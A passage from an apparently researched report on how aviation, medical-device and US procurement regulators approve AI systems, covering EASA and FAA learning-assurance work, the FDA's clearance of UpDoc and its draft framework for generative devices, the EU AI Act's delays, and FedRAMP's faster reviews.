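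Pilots and manufacturers also disagree about how much explanation a regulator should demand. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, considers systems unsuitable for aircraft if nobody can follow their processing. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told the industry panel described in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) that regulators should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technique produced it. Ford's view suits a function that has a conventional backup or a pilot who can easily check the result. It is much weaker where a rare error could cause a crash, because tests cannot detect errors that rare.

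### From assisting a pilot to acting alone

EASA also sorts AI by how much authority it has. These AI levels are separate from the assurance levels, which measure harm. EASA (2026) set out four of them in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities:

- Level 0 collects and analyses information automatically, with no link to a decision.
- Level 1 assists people, either by presenting information (1A) or by supporting their decisions (1B).
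- Level 2 takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or closer collaboration (2B) with a person.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human involvement in real time. People can override its decisions at 3A and cannot at 3B.

PilotEye is a level 1 system because it points out traffic and leaves the flying to the pilot. Its assurance level is C, since a missed or false warning could still cause serious harm.

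Two forecasts for the higher levels agree on 2050 for aircraft that fly themselves but differ by at least five years on human–AI teaming. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that EASA's roadmap put pilot assistance and human–AI teaming in this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035.

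### A standard seven years in the making

Learning assurance needs an agreed standard, like DO-178C for conventional software. Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, and regulators take part. Its first task was a statement of concerns explaining why existing standards do not cover AI. The committee's remit called for the statement within six months, but it was published in April 2021.

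The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A first ballot in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides that the committee showed the FAA that August. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. By October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft and had moved its publication target to 31 December. That date may only mean "some time this year", because EUROCAE's page also gives year-end dates for documents that came out on other days. Guidance on example uses, scheduled in the slides for spring 2026, now has a target of June 2027.

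The first edition, when it appears, will cover only levels C and D, and only frozen models trained on labelled examples. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. It has left reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, to a second edition.

EASA is also still writing its rules for AI. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes general requirements for trustworthy AI in all areas of aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at levels 1 and 2, and it bars safety-related systems from learning while in service. The public could comment until March 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), EASA had still not responded to the comments in September. It had also not published a second proposal, planned for 2026 and meant to connect the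 general requirements to existing rules for particular areas such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Until both are final, the agency can approve an AI system only through special conditions written for the individual project.

The rules and the standard also depend on each other. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried the standard would come too late to support its rulemaking. EASA also wants the standard to reflect experience from real certification projects, which are slow partly because there is no standard.

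### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA started later, around 2022, and chose to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. A company that wants to put machine learning on an aircraft negotiates an "issue paper" with the agency. The paper records what evidence will satisfy the existing regulations in that case, and the FAA expects to turn several such papers into general guidance. In its roadmap, the agency scheduled position papers on specific uses for early 2026 but left the date for formal guidance open. It thought that agreed methods for the most critical learned systems "might be possible in three to five years" (2027 to 2029). Systems that keep learning in flight are a lower priority.

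Collins Aerospace has tried this route with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. A conventional program can already do this, but the network needs less computing power. Collins chose the function because a bad recommendation does little harm, which put it at level D. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data, and test results. After more than a year, the two agreed on an issue paper that describes how the network can meet the requirements.

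Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, take this as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning. That claim is a little generous, because the issue paper settles the method of proof but does not certify a product. Level D also doesn't require line-by-line tracing, which is the hardest problem, so the trial didn't address it.

Work on the higher levels is still at the research stage. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a US government report from July 2026, applies an approach that the FAA and NASA have been exploring as an alternative to line-by-line tracing. The developer argues for three broad properties: that the specification describes what people want, that the system meets the specification, and that the system does nothing else that is dangerous. The FAA considers the third the hardest to show for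 AI.

### PilotEye's moving certification date

Avidyne applied in December 2021 to have PilotEye approved as an addition to a list of existing aircraft models. The FAA leads the review, and EASA checks the work in parallel. The regulators moved quickly at first, and by April 2022 the FAA had written an issue paper and EASA had written its equivalent.

Daedalean's roadmap, *Robust & Safe*, gave 2023 as the certification date and also promised a landing guide that year and an emergency automatic landing system at level B in 2024. In May 2023 Avidyne's president, Dan Schwinn, was still aiming for that year but warned that the system's novelty put the date at risk. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* gave the next target as the end of 2024 or early 2025. Scerri's (2025) *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* reported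 that at the Paris air show in June 2025, Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, hoped for certification at the end of that year.

This last date was probably never realistic, given the audits that remained. Airborne software must pass four audits to be certified, covering in turn the plans, the development, the verification and the final product. PilotEye had passed two by October 2025, and the third had begun that summer. Getting through the first two had taken three and a half years, and the company planned to complete the rest in about six months.

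Destinus, a European drone maker, announced in August 2025 that it would buy Daedalean, and completed the purchase in January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs (about $225 million). AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reported that Destinus would give priority to advanced uncrewed aircraft, though Destinus (2026) said the civil work would continue. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026), a September article in the magazine FLYING, still included PilotEye among the AI products on their way to small aircraft. Five years after the application, neither company seems to have announced a certificate.

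The regulators were not responsible for all five years. They had to work out how to assess such a system while assessing it, but Daedalean also had to collect data over many kinds of terrain and finish the product, and companies have reasons to announce optimistic dates. The public record shows that the technology kept advancing in markets where it needed no certificate. Gouverneur told Scerri that the company was very active in uncrewed and "non-certified military markets", which he called excellent proving grounds. None of these accounts attributes the sale even partly to certification delays. Still, a vision system that cannot yet warn a private pilot about a glider may reach military drones first, where a failure could hurt people on the ground.

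### Has either regulator certified a learned component?

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of AI by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, suggested that the first approved system might be one that warns pilots when they risk running off the end of a runway, followed by traffic detection. In July 2026 EASA certified a runway warning system for Embraer's E2 jets, but Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) describes it as an energy-based system that calculates landing performance in real time. That is an ordinary physics calculation, and the description gives no indication of a learned model.

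Machine learning has already influenced one airborne safety standard. According to the FAA, designers used it to develop the risk models in ACAS X, the latest generation of collision avoidance systems. They did this work in advance and stored the results as tables of numbers, so the aircraft looks up an answer instead of running a neural network.

Neither regulator appears to have certified a neural network for a safety-critical function by early December 2026. AOPA reported in October 2025 that none existed anywhere in civil aviation. In its September 2026 paper, EASA listed its guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product. A level D approval such as Collins's could have gone through without publicity, but a level C approval would probably have been announced, because PilotEye's makers are eager to be first.

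### Language models stay on the ground

Large language models fit these rules much worse than the small, single-purpose networks discussed above. Their developers cannot define the operational domain, because users can type anything, and cannot show that billions of pages of training text represent it. Most language models also go through reinforcement learning, which the first edition of ED-324 leaves out. They also sometimes state falsehoods confidently, a risk the European Cockpit Association raises in its objections to AI in the cockpit. EASA's September conference had a session on language models as a research topic, but no company appears to have proposed one for flight controls.

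The rules are looser for tools used on the ground, because a person can check the output before it affects an aircraft. Under EASA's proposal, a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without checking it, the tool needs a qualification in proportion to the risk. The FAA holds companies responsible for their documents, however they produce them. It also planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI, in a system or in the paperwork, early in a project.

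This leaves room for several uses. In maintenance, Siff describes PlaneDNA, which uses AI to digitise and analyse aircraft records. The software needs no aircraft certificate because it is not part of the aircraft, and a qualified mechanic still has to sign for the work. The ten finalists in EASA's "AI Olympics" in September included Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements, and a system that analyses safety reports. Reaching the final did not mean EASA had approved them, but under its test neither would need approval as long as engineers verify the results. JetBlue uses machine learning to predict delays and adjust its gates, crews and schedules (Military Aerospace, *JetBlue adopts Collins Aerospace predictive analytics to improve flight operations*, 2025). That system makes forecasts and is not a language model, and the airline presumably needed little more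 than a contract to start using it.

Some assistance reaches the cockpit without aircraft certification, on devices that pilots carry aboard. Since 2015 the research organisation MITRE has been developing a "digital copilot" with FAA funding. It uses speech recognition to follow radio calls and reminds the pilot, for example, to report at the point a controller named. By 2023 ForeFlight, which makes flight-planning apps for tablets, had adopted some of its features. A private pilot's tablet is not part of the aircraft's approved design, although airlines need permission to use such devices in place of paper manuals. A pilot may therefore be using AI even if the aircraft has no certified AI.

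Language models may eventually shorten certification. The FAA notes that no one person can read and remember everything about a modern aircraft's design, and it suggests that a single model might one day review all the compliance reports and find gaps between them. It lists this as a research topic and gives no date. The model could report a discrepancy that doesn't exist or miss a real one, so under EASA's test the regulator's staff would still have to check its findings, at least until someone has qualified the model.

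## How do medical device rules treat language models?

Medicine has gone much further with machine learning than aviation has. A spokesperson for the parent department of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with an AI component by autumn 2026. The spokesperson said none of them was a generative AI device, meaning one whose model produces text, images or other content. A June 2026 announcement by UpDoc, a Californian company, seems to conflict with this. UpDoc called its product the first FDA-cleared clinical AI platform for real-time patient care and said it uses language models to talk to patients.

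Both accounts may be accurate. The FDA cleared UpDoc's software as a drug dose calculator, and neither of the two documents it published about the decision contains the words "language model". How device law treats a product depends on what the product is for and how much harm it could do. A language model can therefore pass through review as one component of another product, or go unreviewed because nobody sells it for a medical purpose.

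### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I products, such as tongue depressors, need no review before sale. Nearly all other devices take one of three routes.

| Route | Kind of device | Main evidence | FDA's target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to one already on sale, usually moderate risk | Comparison with the older device, laboratory and software tests, sometimes clinical data | 90 days |
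| De Novo classification | New in kind, low or moderate risk | Proof that benefits outweigh risks, often with a clinical study | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | High risk, such as implanted defibrillators | Clinical trials of safety and effectiveness, and usually a factory inspection | 180 days, or 320 if an outside panel advises |

In a 510(k) filing, the maker names an older device, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. It does not have to show that patients do better. A maker with no predicate can file a De Novo request, in which the FDA assesses the product without comparing it to an older device. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new category of device, and competitors can use the product as a predicate for their own 510(k) filings. The first company in a new field therefore does expensive work that later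 companies can reuse.

The targets count only the days when the file is with the FDA, so the clock stops when reviewers ask for more information. The company can take up to 180 days to reply. In calendar time, a 510(k) usually takes four or five months, and the other two routes often take about a year. These figures leave out the years a company may spend gathering evidence before it files.

The FDA keeps a public list of authorised AI devices. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, the list grew from 950 devices in August 2024 to more than 1,250 in July 2025, or roughly 27 a month. Most rely on predictive models, which estimate or classify something. About three quarters are for radiology, such as software that flags a suspected bleed on a head scan, and nearly all came through the 510(k) route. Radiology software suits the existing rules because its input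 is always a scan and a specialist can check the answer.

The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to generative tools that draft radiology reports from chest X-rays and to one that analyses pathology images. This status gives companies faster and closer contact with reviewers, but does not allow them to sell the product.

### UpDoc: conversation around a calculator

UpDoc's software helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments. The doctor sets a plan in a web portal, choosing the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and the rule for changing the dose. The patient talks or types to an app, which collects glucose readings, doses taken, meals and symptoms. A separate part of the software, the "Clinical Service", applies the doctor's rule to those data to calculate the next dose, which the app gives to the patient.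 If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The language model in UpDoc's device apparently handles only the conversation. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, infers this design from UpDoc's patents and the agency's documents. Innolitics thinks the narrow design explains why UpDoc could use the 510(k) route instead of a De Novo request.

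UpDoc's predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav System, which also calculates insulin doses from a doctor's prescription but takes the patient's data by keypad. Both devices fall under a regulation titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", an old category for software that applies formulas. Legally, UpDoc's chat and voice interface was a new way to enter data into an existing type of calculator.

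The company reported three kinds of test in its 510(k) summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter:

- software testing, under the international standard for medical device software;
- cybersecurity testing;
- human factors testing, which checks whether people can use the device without dangerous mistakes.

Under clinical testing, UpDoc wrote, "No clinical testing was performed." The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* gives a little more detail. The human factors studies included clinicians, as well as patients with varying experience of technology and of managing diabetes. UpDoc also had to document its software to the standard for products with a "major level of concern", because a wrong insulin dose can seriously hurt someone.

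Neither document gives an error rate for the conversation, and fixed code can calculate perfectly from a wrong number. Suppose a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150. If the target range is 80 to 130, the code would treat a normal reading as high and might raise the dose. Safeguards limit the harm: by default a single change cannot exceed 20% of the dose, increases come at least three days apart, and a new symptom stops them. The FDA may also have seen unpublished tests of the conversation, since companies can keep trade secrets out of these summaries. But the public cannot tell from the published record how often the software mishears a patient, or which model it uses. Press reports in 2024 named several, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

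Little of the delay came from the regulator. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, the agency received the filing on 29 September 2025 and cleared the device on 23 December, 85 days later. The research behind the product began with a Stanford randomised trial of a voice assistant for insulin prescriptions, which ran from 24 March 2021 to 1 December 2022. The device was cleared four years and nine months after the trial began, and the FDA's review took up about 5% of that time. UpDoc announced its first deployments, at Cleveland Clinic and other health systems, on 25 June 2026, six months after clearance. Innolitics was not sure whether that announcement referred to this clearance or to a newer one that the FDA had yet to publish.

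The trial is also weak evidence about the current product. It ended the day after ChatGPT came out and more than three months before GPT-4 was released, so it could not have tested the models that UpDoc was using in 2024. At most it supports the general idea of adjusting insulin by voice.

### Updating a device without a new filing

A maker normally needs a new 510(k) clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The rule causes little trouble for a surgical clamp, but companies may want to retrain AI software every few months. They would then have to either file constantly or let their products fall further behind.

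The FDA lets a maker update a device without a new filing if the update stays within a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes which changes it wants to make, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress wrote them into law.

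UpDoc's plan covers five kinds of change (the FDA's reviewers wrote "six" but listed five). The company may adjust default settings, add newly approved insulins, add dosing features such as carbohydrate counting, redesign the screens and accept data from new sources. Every automated test must pass before release. Glucose readings imported from another device must match typed entries exactly.

Every update under the plan must keep the "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same data always give the same dose, and must not change the core clinical decisions. UpDoc therefore cannot use the plan to let a language model choose the dose. It would break the law if it released such a change without a new clearance.

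The limit protects the calculator better than it protects the conversation. None of the five categories covers replacing the language model, but a company that rents models from a cloud provider will have to replace them when the provider retires old versions. A replacement needs a new filing if it could significantly affect safety, and the company initially makes that judgement itself. The plan also treats adding Spanish or Mandarin as a change to the screens and patient instructions. If patients can then speak to the app in Mandarin, their safety also depends on how well the model understands it.

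### Why a representative sample is not enough

UpDoc avoided the harder problem by keeping the language model out of the decision. On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on products in which the model does play a part in decisions. Its 30-page discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, contains 26 questions. The paper is neither guidance nor proposed policy, and the agency left open whether its current legal powers would cover the ideas in it. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA's work on AI devices in general similarly began with a discussion paper in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later.

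Conventional AI devices are fairly simple to test. A company that sells software for spotting broken wrists collects a few thousand X-rays, asks specialists which ones show a fracture, runs the software and counts its mistakes. If the X-rays resemble those in ordinary hospitals, the error rate in the test predicts the error rate in use well.

The FDA doubts that this works for generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that a generative device may accept so many inputs, and give so many answers, that testing a representative sample becomes impractical. Even if a patient could say only 20 different things at each of ten turns, there would be about 10 trillion possible conversations.

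Pollsters can forecast an election from a sample of a few thousand people, even though tens of millions vote, because they know roughly who votes. Nobody knows before launch what patients will type into a medical chatbot, and patients may start asking riskier questions once they trust it. Aviation regulators have the same difficulty defining a language model's operational domain. Errors in a model's answers are also hard to count, because the model can answer the same question differently on different days, and because doctors often disagree about which answer is best, so someone must first decide what counts as an error.

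### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA's proposed alternative, which it calls a competency-based approach, borrows from the way doctors are licensed. Medical schools and licensing boards test a doctor's knowledge and judgement rather than every case the doctor will meet, supervise early practice, and keep checking afterwards. The FDA's approach would apply to the finished product, including its instructions, guardrails and screens, because the general-purpose foundation model underneath may behave quite differently inside a product.

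The process would start with benchmarking, or standard tests run outside the clinic. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements of this benchmarking. Three concern safety: whether the device recognises an emergency, stays within its intended use when users try to manipulate it, and indicates when it is uncertain. Four concern clinical skill, including medical knowledge, asking the right follow-up questions and getting weight-based doses right. Two test whether the results hold up when users rephrase a question or speak a different dialect. The last applies only to AI agents and covers behaviour such as stopping for human approval before an irreversible action.

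Exams are an imperfect guide to doctors, and probably a worse one to language models. The FDA warns that a model may already have seen a public benchmark during training, in which case a high score may reflect memory more than skill. It is therefore also considering "clinical confirmation", for which it describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

1. The company runs the device on the records of past patients.
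2. The device runs alongside live care, but staff do not see its output.
3. Trained actors play patients and consult it.
4. Clinicians judge how it handled real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients who use it, sometimes in a randomised trial.

A low-risk product might not need a study with new patients. For open-ended answers, the standard could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. According to the law firm WSGR, the agency also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would get without it, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. A chatbot that is worse than the median doctor could fail the comparison with clinicians but pass this one in a county with no doctor.

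Other language models could do some of the marking, provided they are independent of both the company and the model's developer. This would make testing much cheaper. But expert reviewers catch clinical subtleties that automated scores tend to miss, as FDA scientists noted in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), so people would still have to check a sample of the marks.

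### Two axes of risk

How much evidence a company needs would depend on the product's position on a grid. One axis measures what the software does. At the low end it gives information that does not direct the user towards any action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. Next comes information that does direct action, then action under a clinician's supervision, and finally action with no supervision. The other axis measures how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reports the agency's own examples:

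| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the user what to do | Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department |
| Acts with no supervision | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A company could not lower its product's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction. A product for patients might also rank higher than the same product for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Reviewers would count errors of too much caution as well as too little, so a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would also do badly.

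The FDA lists advice on adjusting long-acting insulin as an example of high-risk information. UpDoc gives patients this kind of advice, and it passed FDA review without clinical testing. The doctor's plan and the fixed code presumably lower the risk, but the FDA has not explained how much weight it would give such safeguards. Covington also notes that the agency does not match regions of the grid to the three existing device classes or to particular amounts of evidence.

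### Trading evidence before sale for monitoring after it

The most important question for approval speed is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if the company monitors it closely after launch. The company might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for a gradual decline in performance.

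Innolitics strongly supports requiring less study before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterward, and argued for this at an FDA meeting in November 2024. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the product in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm's clients would save money, but the argument has some force for software that changes every few months. The obvious objection is that monitoring catches failures only after they have affected patients.

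The trade also needs effective monitoring, and Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be. The FDA may be slow to agree to the trade in any case. A device regulation specialist recalls in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) that the agency made a similar offer in earlier guidance and has been reluctant to follow through.

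Monitoring is harder when the device maker does not control the model. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files on their training data, known failures and plans for updates. Device makers could then cite these files in their own filings. The agency concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Submitting a file would not get the model approved for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe.

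### Responses to the consultation

The consultation closed on 19 October 2026 and drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and device companies all took part.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes for thinking about risk, but asks for objective criteria and worked examples because two reviewers could now place the same product differently. It worries that sharp boundaries on the grid would tempt companies to design around a line instead of reducing the risk. It also objects to treating products for patients as riskier by default. An app that collects questions for the next appointment is much safer than one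 that immediately changes a prescription.

The Chamber dislikes general "competency" too, and wants the FDA to test the specific tasks a device is for. That seems right for a product like UpDoc. An open-ended chatbot is harder to test this way, because people will also use it for tasks that aren't listed, and the tests would miss those. The FDA's proposed tests of whether a device stays within its scope would cover at least some of that gap.

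Lenz is less impressed by the new vocabulary, arguing that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. She thinks the FDA skipped the earlier question of how a company should specify what a generative device must do, and nobody can derive a pass mark without that specification.

Doctors' and hospitals' groups are more concerned about blame. They want developers to be accountable for the safety and performance of these devices because, they say, developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Under the Pentagon security authorisations described earlier, by contrast, the agency that wants the tool accepts the risk.

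### Which products count as devices

All of this applies only to medical devices, and most language models are not legally devices. Under the US definition, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA wrote in the discussion paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". In another paper, it accepted that a foundation model may not itself be a device, even when a device relies on it.

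In 2016 Congress also excluded several kinds of software from device rules, including administrative tools, programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease, and some software that supports clinical decisions. Decision-support software is excluded only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information of the kind clinicians normally discuss. It must make recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software.

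The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in its revised January 2026 guidance. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, generally counted as a device. The agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that reads scans is still a device. The agency also considers software a device if it is for emergencies in which a doctor has no time to check its reasoning.

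This change makes it easier to sell language models to doctors without a filing. It leaves the condition about independent review as the main safeguard, which is weak for these models because they can write a clear justification, with references, for a wrong answer. Doctors can check the references, but the product saves them time only if they do not check everything.

Many other products fall outside review. Tools that draft a doctor's notes or handle paperwork usually count as administrative. In 2024, the glucose monitor company Dexcom added a generative feature that gives users wellness recommendations based on their readings, and said the feature needed no filing. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She expects companies to keep doing so until the rules are clearer,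 because none of them wants to be the test case.

General chatbots also fall outside medical device rules, as long as their makers do not offer them for medical purposes. UpDoc needed clearance to pass on a dose that a doctor's own rule had determined, but a person with diabetes can ask an ordinary chatbot how much insulin to take and get an answer without a doctor's plan, fixed code or a 20% limit.

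The FDA's pilot programme TEMPO also lets selected companies supply digital health devices and collect data on patients before any authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent. A generative device can therefore reach patients in the United States even though, according to the government, the FDA has not yet authorised one.

### Europe's postponed rules

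Under the European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices, private organisations called notified bodies assess most medical software, generally including software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The assessment often takes more than a year. The EU has no close equivalent of the 510(k) route, so a company cannot rely on resemblance to an older product in the same way. As in the United States, whether software is a device depends on the maker's intended purpose.

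The AI Act adds a second set of duties. If a device uses AI and needs assessment by a notified body, the Act classes it as high-risk, and its maker must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as prioritising emergency patients, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

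Companies can keep releasing medical AI products while the Act's safety duties are postponed. Until August 2028, notified bodies will go on assessing these products under the older device rules, which contain little about training data. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid large changes, even ones that would make the device safer.

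## Is the delay between a model's release and its use by institutions getting shorter?

The delay is getting shorter for office chatbots. In mid-2024 the US government took more than a year on average to clear a company's cloud service for civilian agencies. By July 2026 a company with a cleared AI service could add a new model and tell its government customers afterwards. Little has improved elsewhere. The average weapon programme takes longer than it did a year ago, and neither aviation regulator appears to have certified a neural network for a safety-critical job.

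The times in this table have different starting points, so each is listed with its own. FedRAMP, in the fifth row, is the federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services for the whole government.

| Field | What needs approval | Who approves | Typical time | Does an update need a new approval? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US weapon programmes | The design and production of one weapon | Senior defence officials, with money from Congress | Over 12 years from programme start to first usable capability | Often, if the design changes substantially |
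| Chatbots on GenAI.mil | A service, for data up to a given Impact Level | The Pentagon official who signs the ATO | 8 weeks from public release for a new model from an existing supplier; 29 weeks from announcement for a new supplier | Apparently no new ATO, but officials must still add each model |
| Learned aircraft functions | One function, at a set assurance level | FAA or EASA | No certificate yet; PilotEye is five years past its application | Yes, for each newly trained version |
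| Medical devices with AI | One product for a stated use | FDA | 4–5 months from filing for a 510(k); often about a year on other routes | Only for a significant change outside an agreed plan |
| AI services in civilian agencies | The security of a cloud service, then its use at one agency | FedRAMP, then an agency official | From 5 weeks for the fastest security reviews to 2 years for a new contract | No; the company gives notice afterwards |
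| Banks' models | One model for one use | The bank's own staff; examiners look later | No published figure | Yes after a material change to a conventional model; unsettled for generative AI |

### Civilian agencies: from permission to notice

A chatbot needs two security decisions before a civil servant may use it. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, reviews the service once, and an official at each agency then uses that review to decide whether to issue an authorization to operate (ATO). FedRAMP now calls its decision a certification. The certification covers data protection, so it is more like the Pentagon's Impact Levels than an aircraft certificate. FedRAMP is replacing its low, moderate and high grades with Classes B, C and D, and adding a new entry level, Class A.

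The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, runs FedRAMP and announced a faster process called 20x in March 2025. Companies used to describe their safeguards in long documents and find an agency to sponsor their application. Under 20x they supply measurements of how well the safeguards work, and AI services no longer need a sponsor. GSA (2025) reported that by August 2025 the time for an authorisation had fallen from over a year to about five weeks.

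That figure presumably covers only the review of a finished application, because ChatGPT took much longer. On 18 August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) opened a fast track for chatbots that at least five large agencies wanted and that could meet the requirements within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first on the list and planned to finish at the low level by early November. At the end of December, GSA's *AI in action* (2025) still listed the first three fast-track authorisations as due in January. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had reached the moderate level, 36 weeks after FedRAMP listed the product. Some of the extra time was probably spent qualifying for the higher level.

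Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reports that FedRAMP took more than 17 months after announcing the 20x process to grant the first Class A certification. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first company to reach Class C under the final rules around the beginning of November 2026. ChatGPT and about 25 other products, including Google's Gemini for Government, received their certifications during the pilot phase. Nearly 100 products were in the queue, including some from Anthropic.

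The treatment of updates has changed even more. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes the older procedure. A company that wanted to add a model to an approved AI service first met the agency's authorising official, then hired an independent assessor, who wrote a test plan for the official to approve. After the company made the change, the assessor tested it, and the official decided whether to accept the result or send it back. A company with several government customers could face several such officials.

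In February, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) dropped the requirement for companies to get permission before making significant changes, and acknowledged that this requirement had been among the main reasons they built separate government versions of their products. FedRAMP published the detailed rules on 24 June in *Significant Change Notification* (2026). Under these rules, a company that adds a model to an approved AI service must notify its government customers within 10 business days after finishing, as long as the change does not expose federal data to new services. Companies could start using the rules on 4 July 2026, and they become compulsory in 2027. The notice must cover any new security risks, but FedRAMP does not ask for evidence of how well the new model answers.

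For these services the access lag can now fall to zero. It was already close to zero for one product in April 2026, when agencies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise got OpenAI's most powerful models, including GPT-5.5. But an agency using a different supplier could get an older model. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*, GPT-5.4 reached Amazon's government cloud in June, the same month Amazon offered GPT-5.5 to its commercial customers.

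### Contracts and bulk deals

Once a product passes security review, buying it can take an agency longer than the review did. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, a January 2026 audit, officials at all five agencies studied complained that normal buying schedules fit AI badly. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said a standard contract can take two years to award, with internal approval alone taking up to a year. They said agencies buying at that pace are no longer buying innovation. A GSA official also gave a reason to avoid long commitments, comparing today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s, when a buyer could easily have chosen AltaVista just before Google overtook it.

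Agencies can save time by ordering through an existing contract. The federal disaster agency, FEMA, did this to get software that helps towns write hazard plans, because it would have missed its deadlines with a new contract. It then could not add a requirement that the supplier test and improve the software after the sale.

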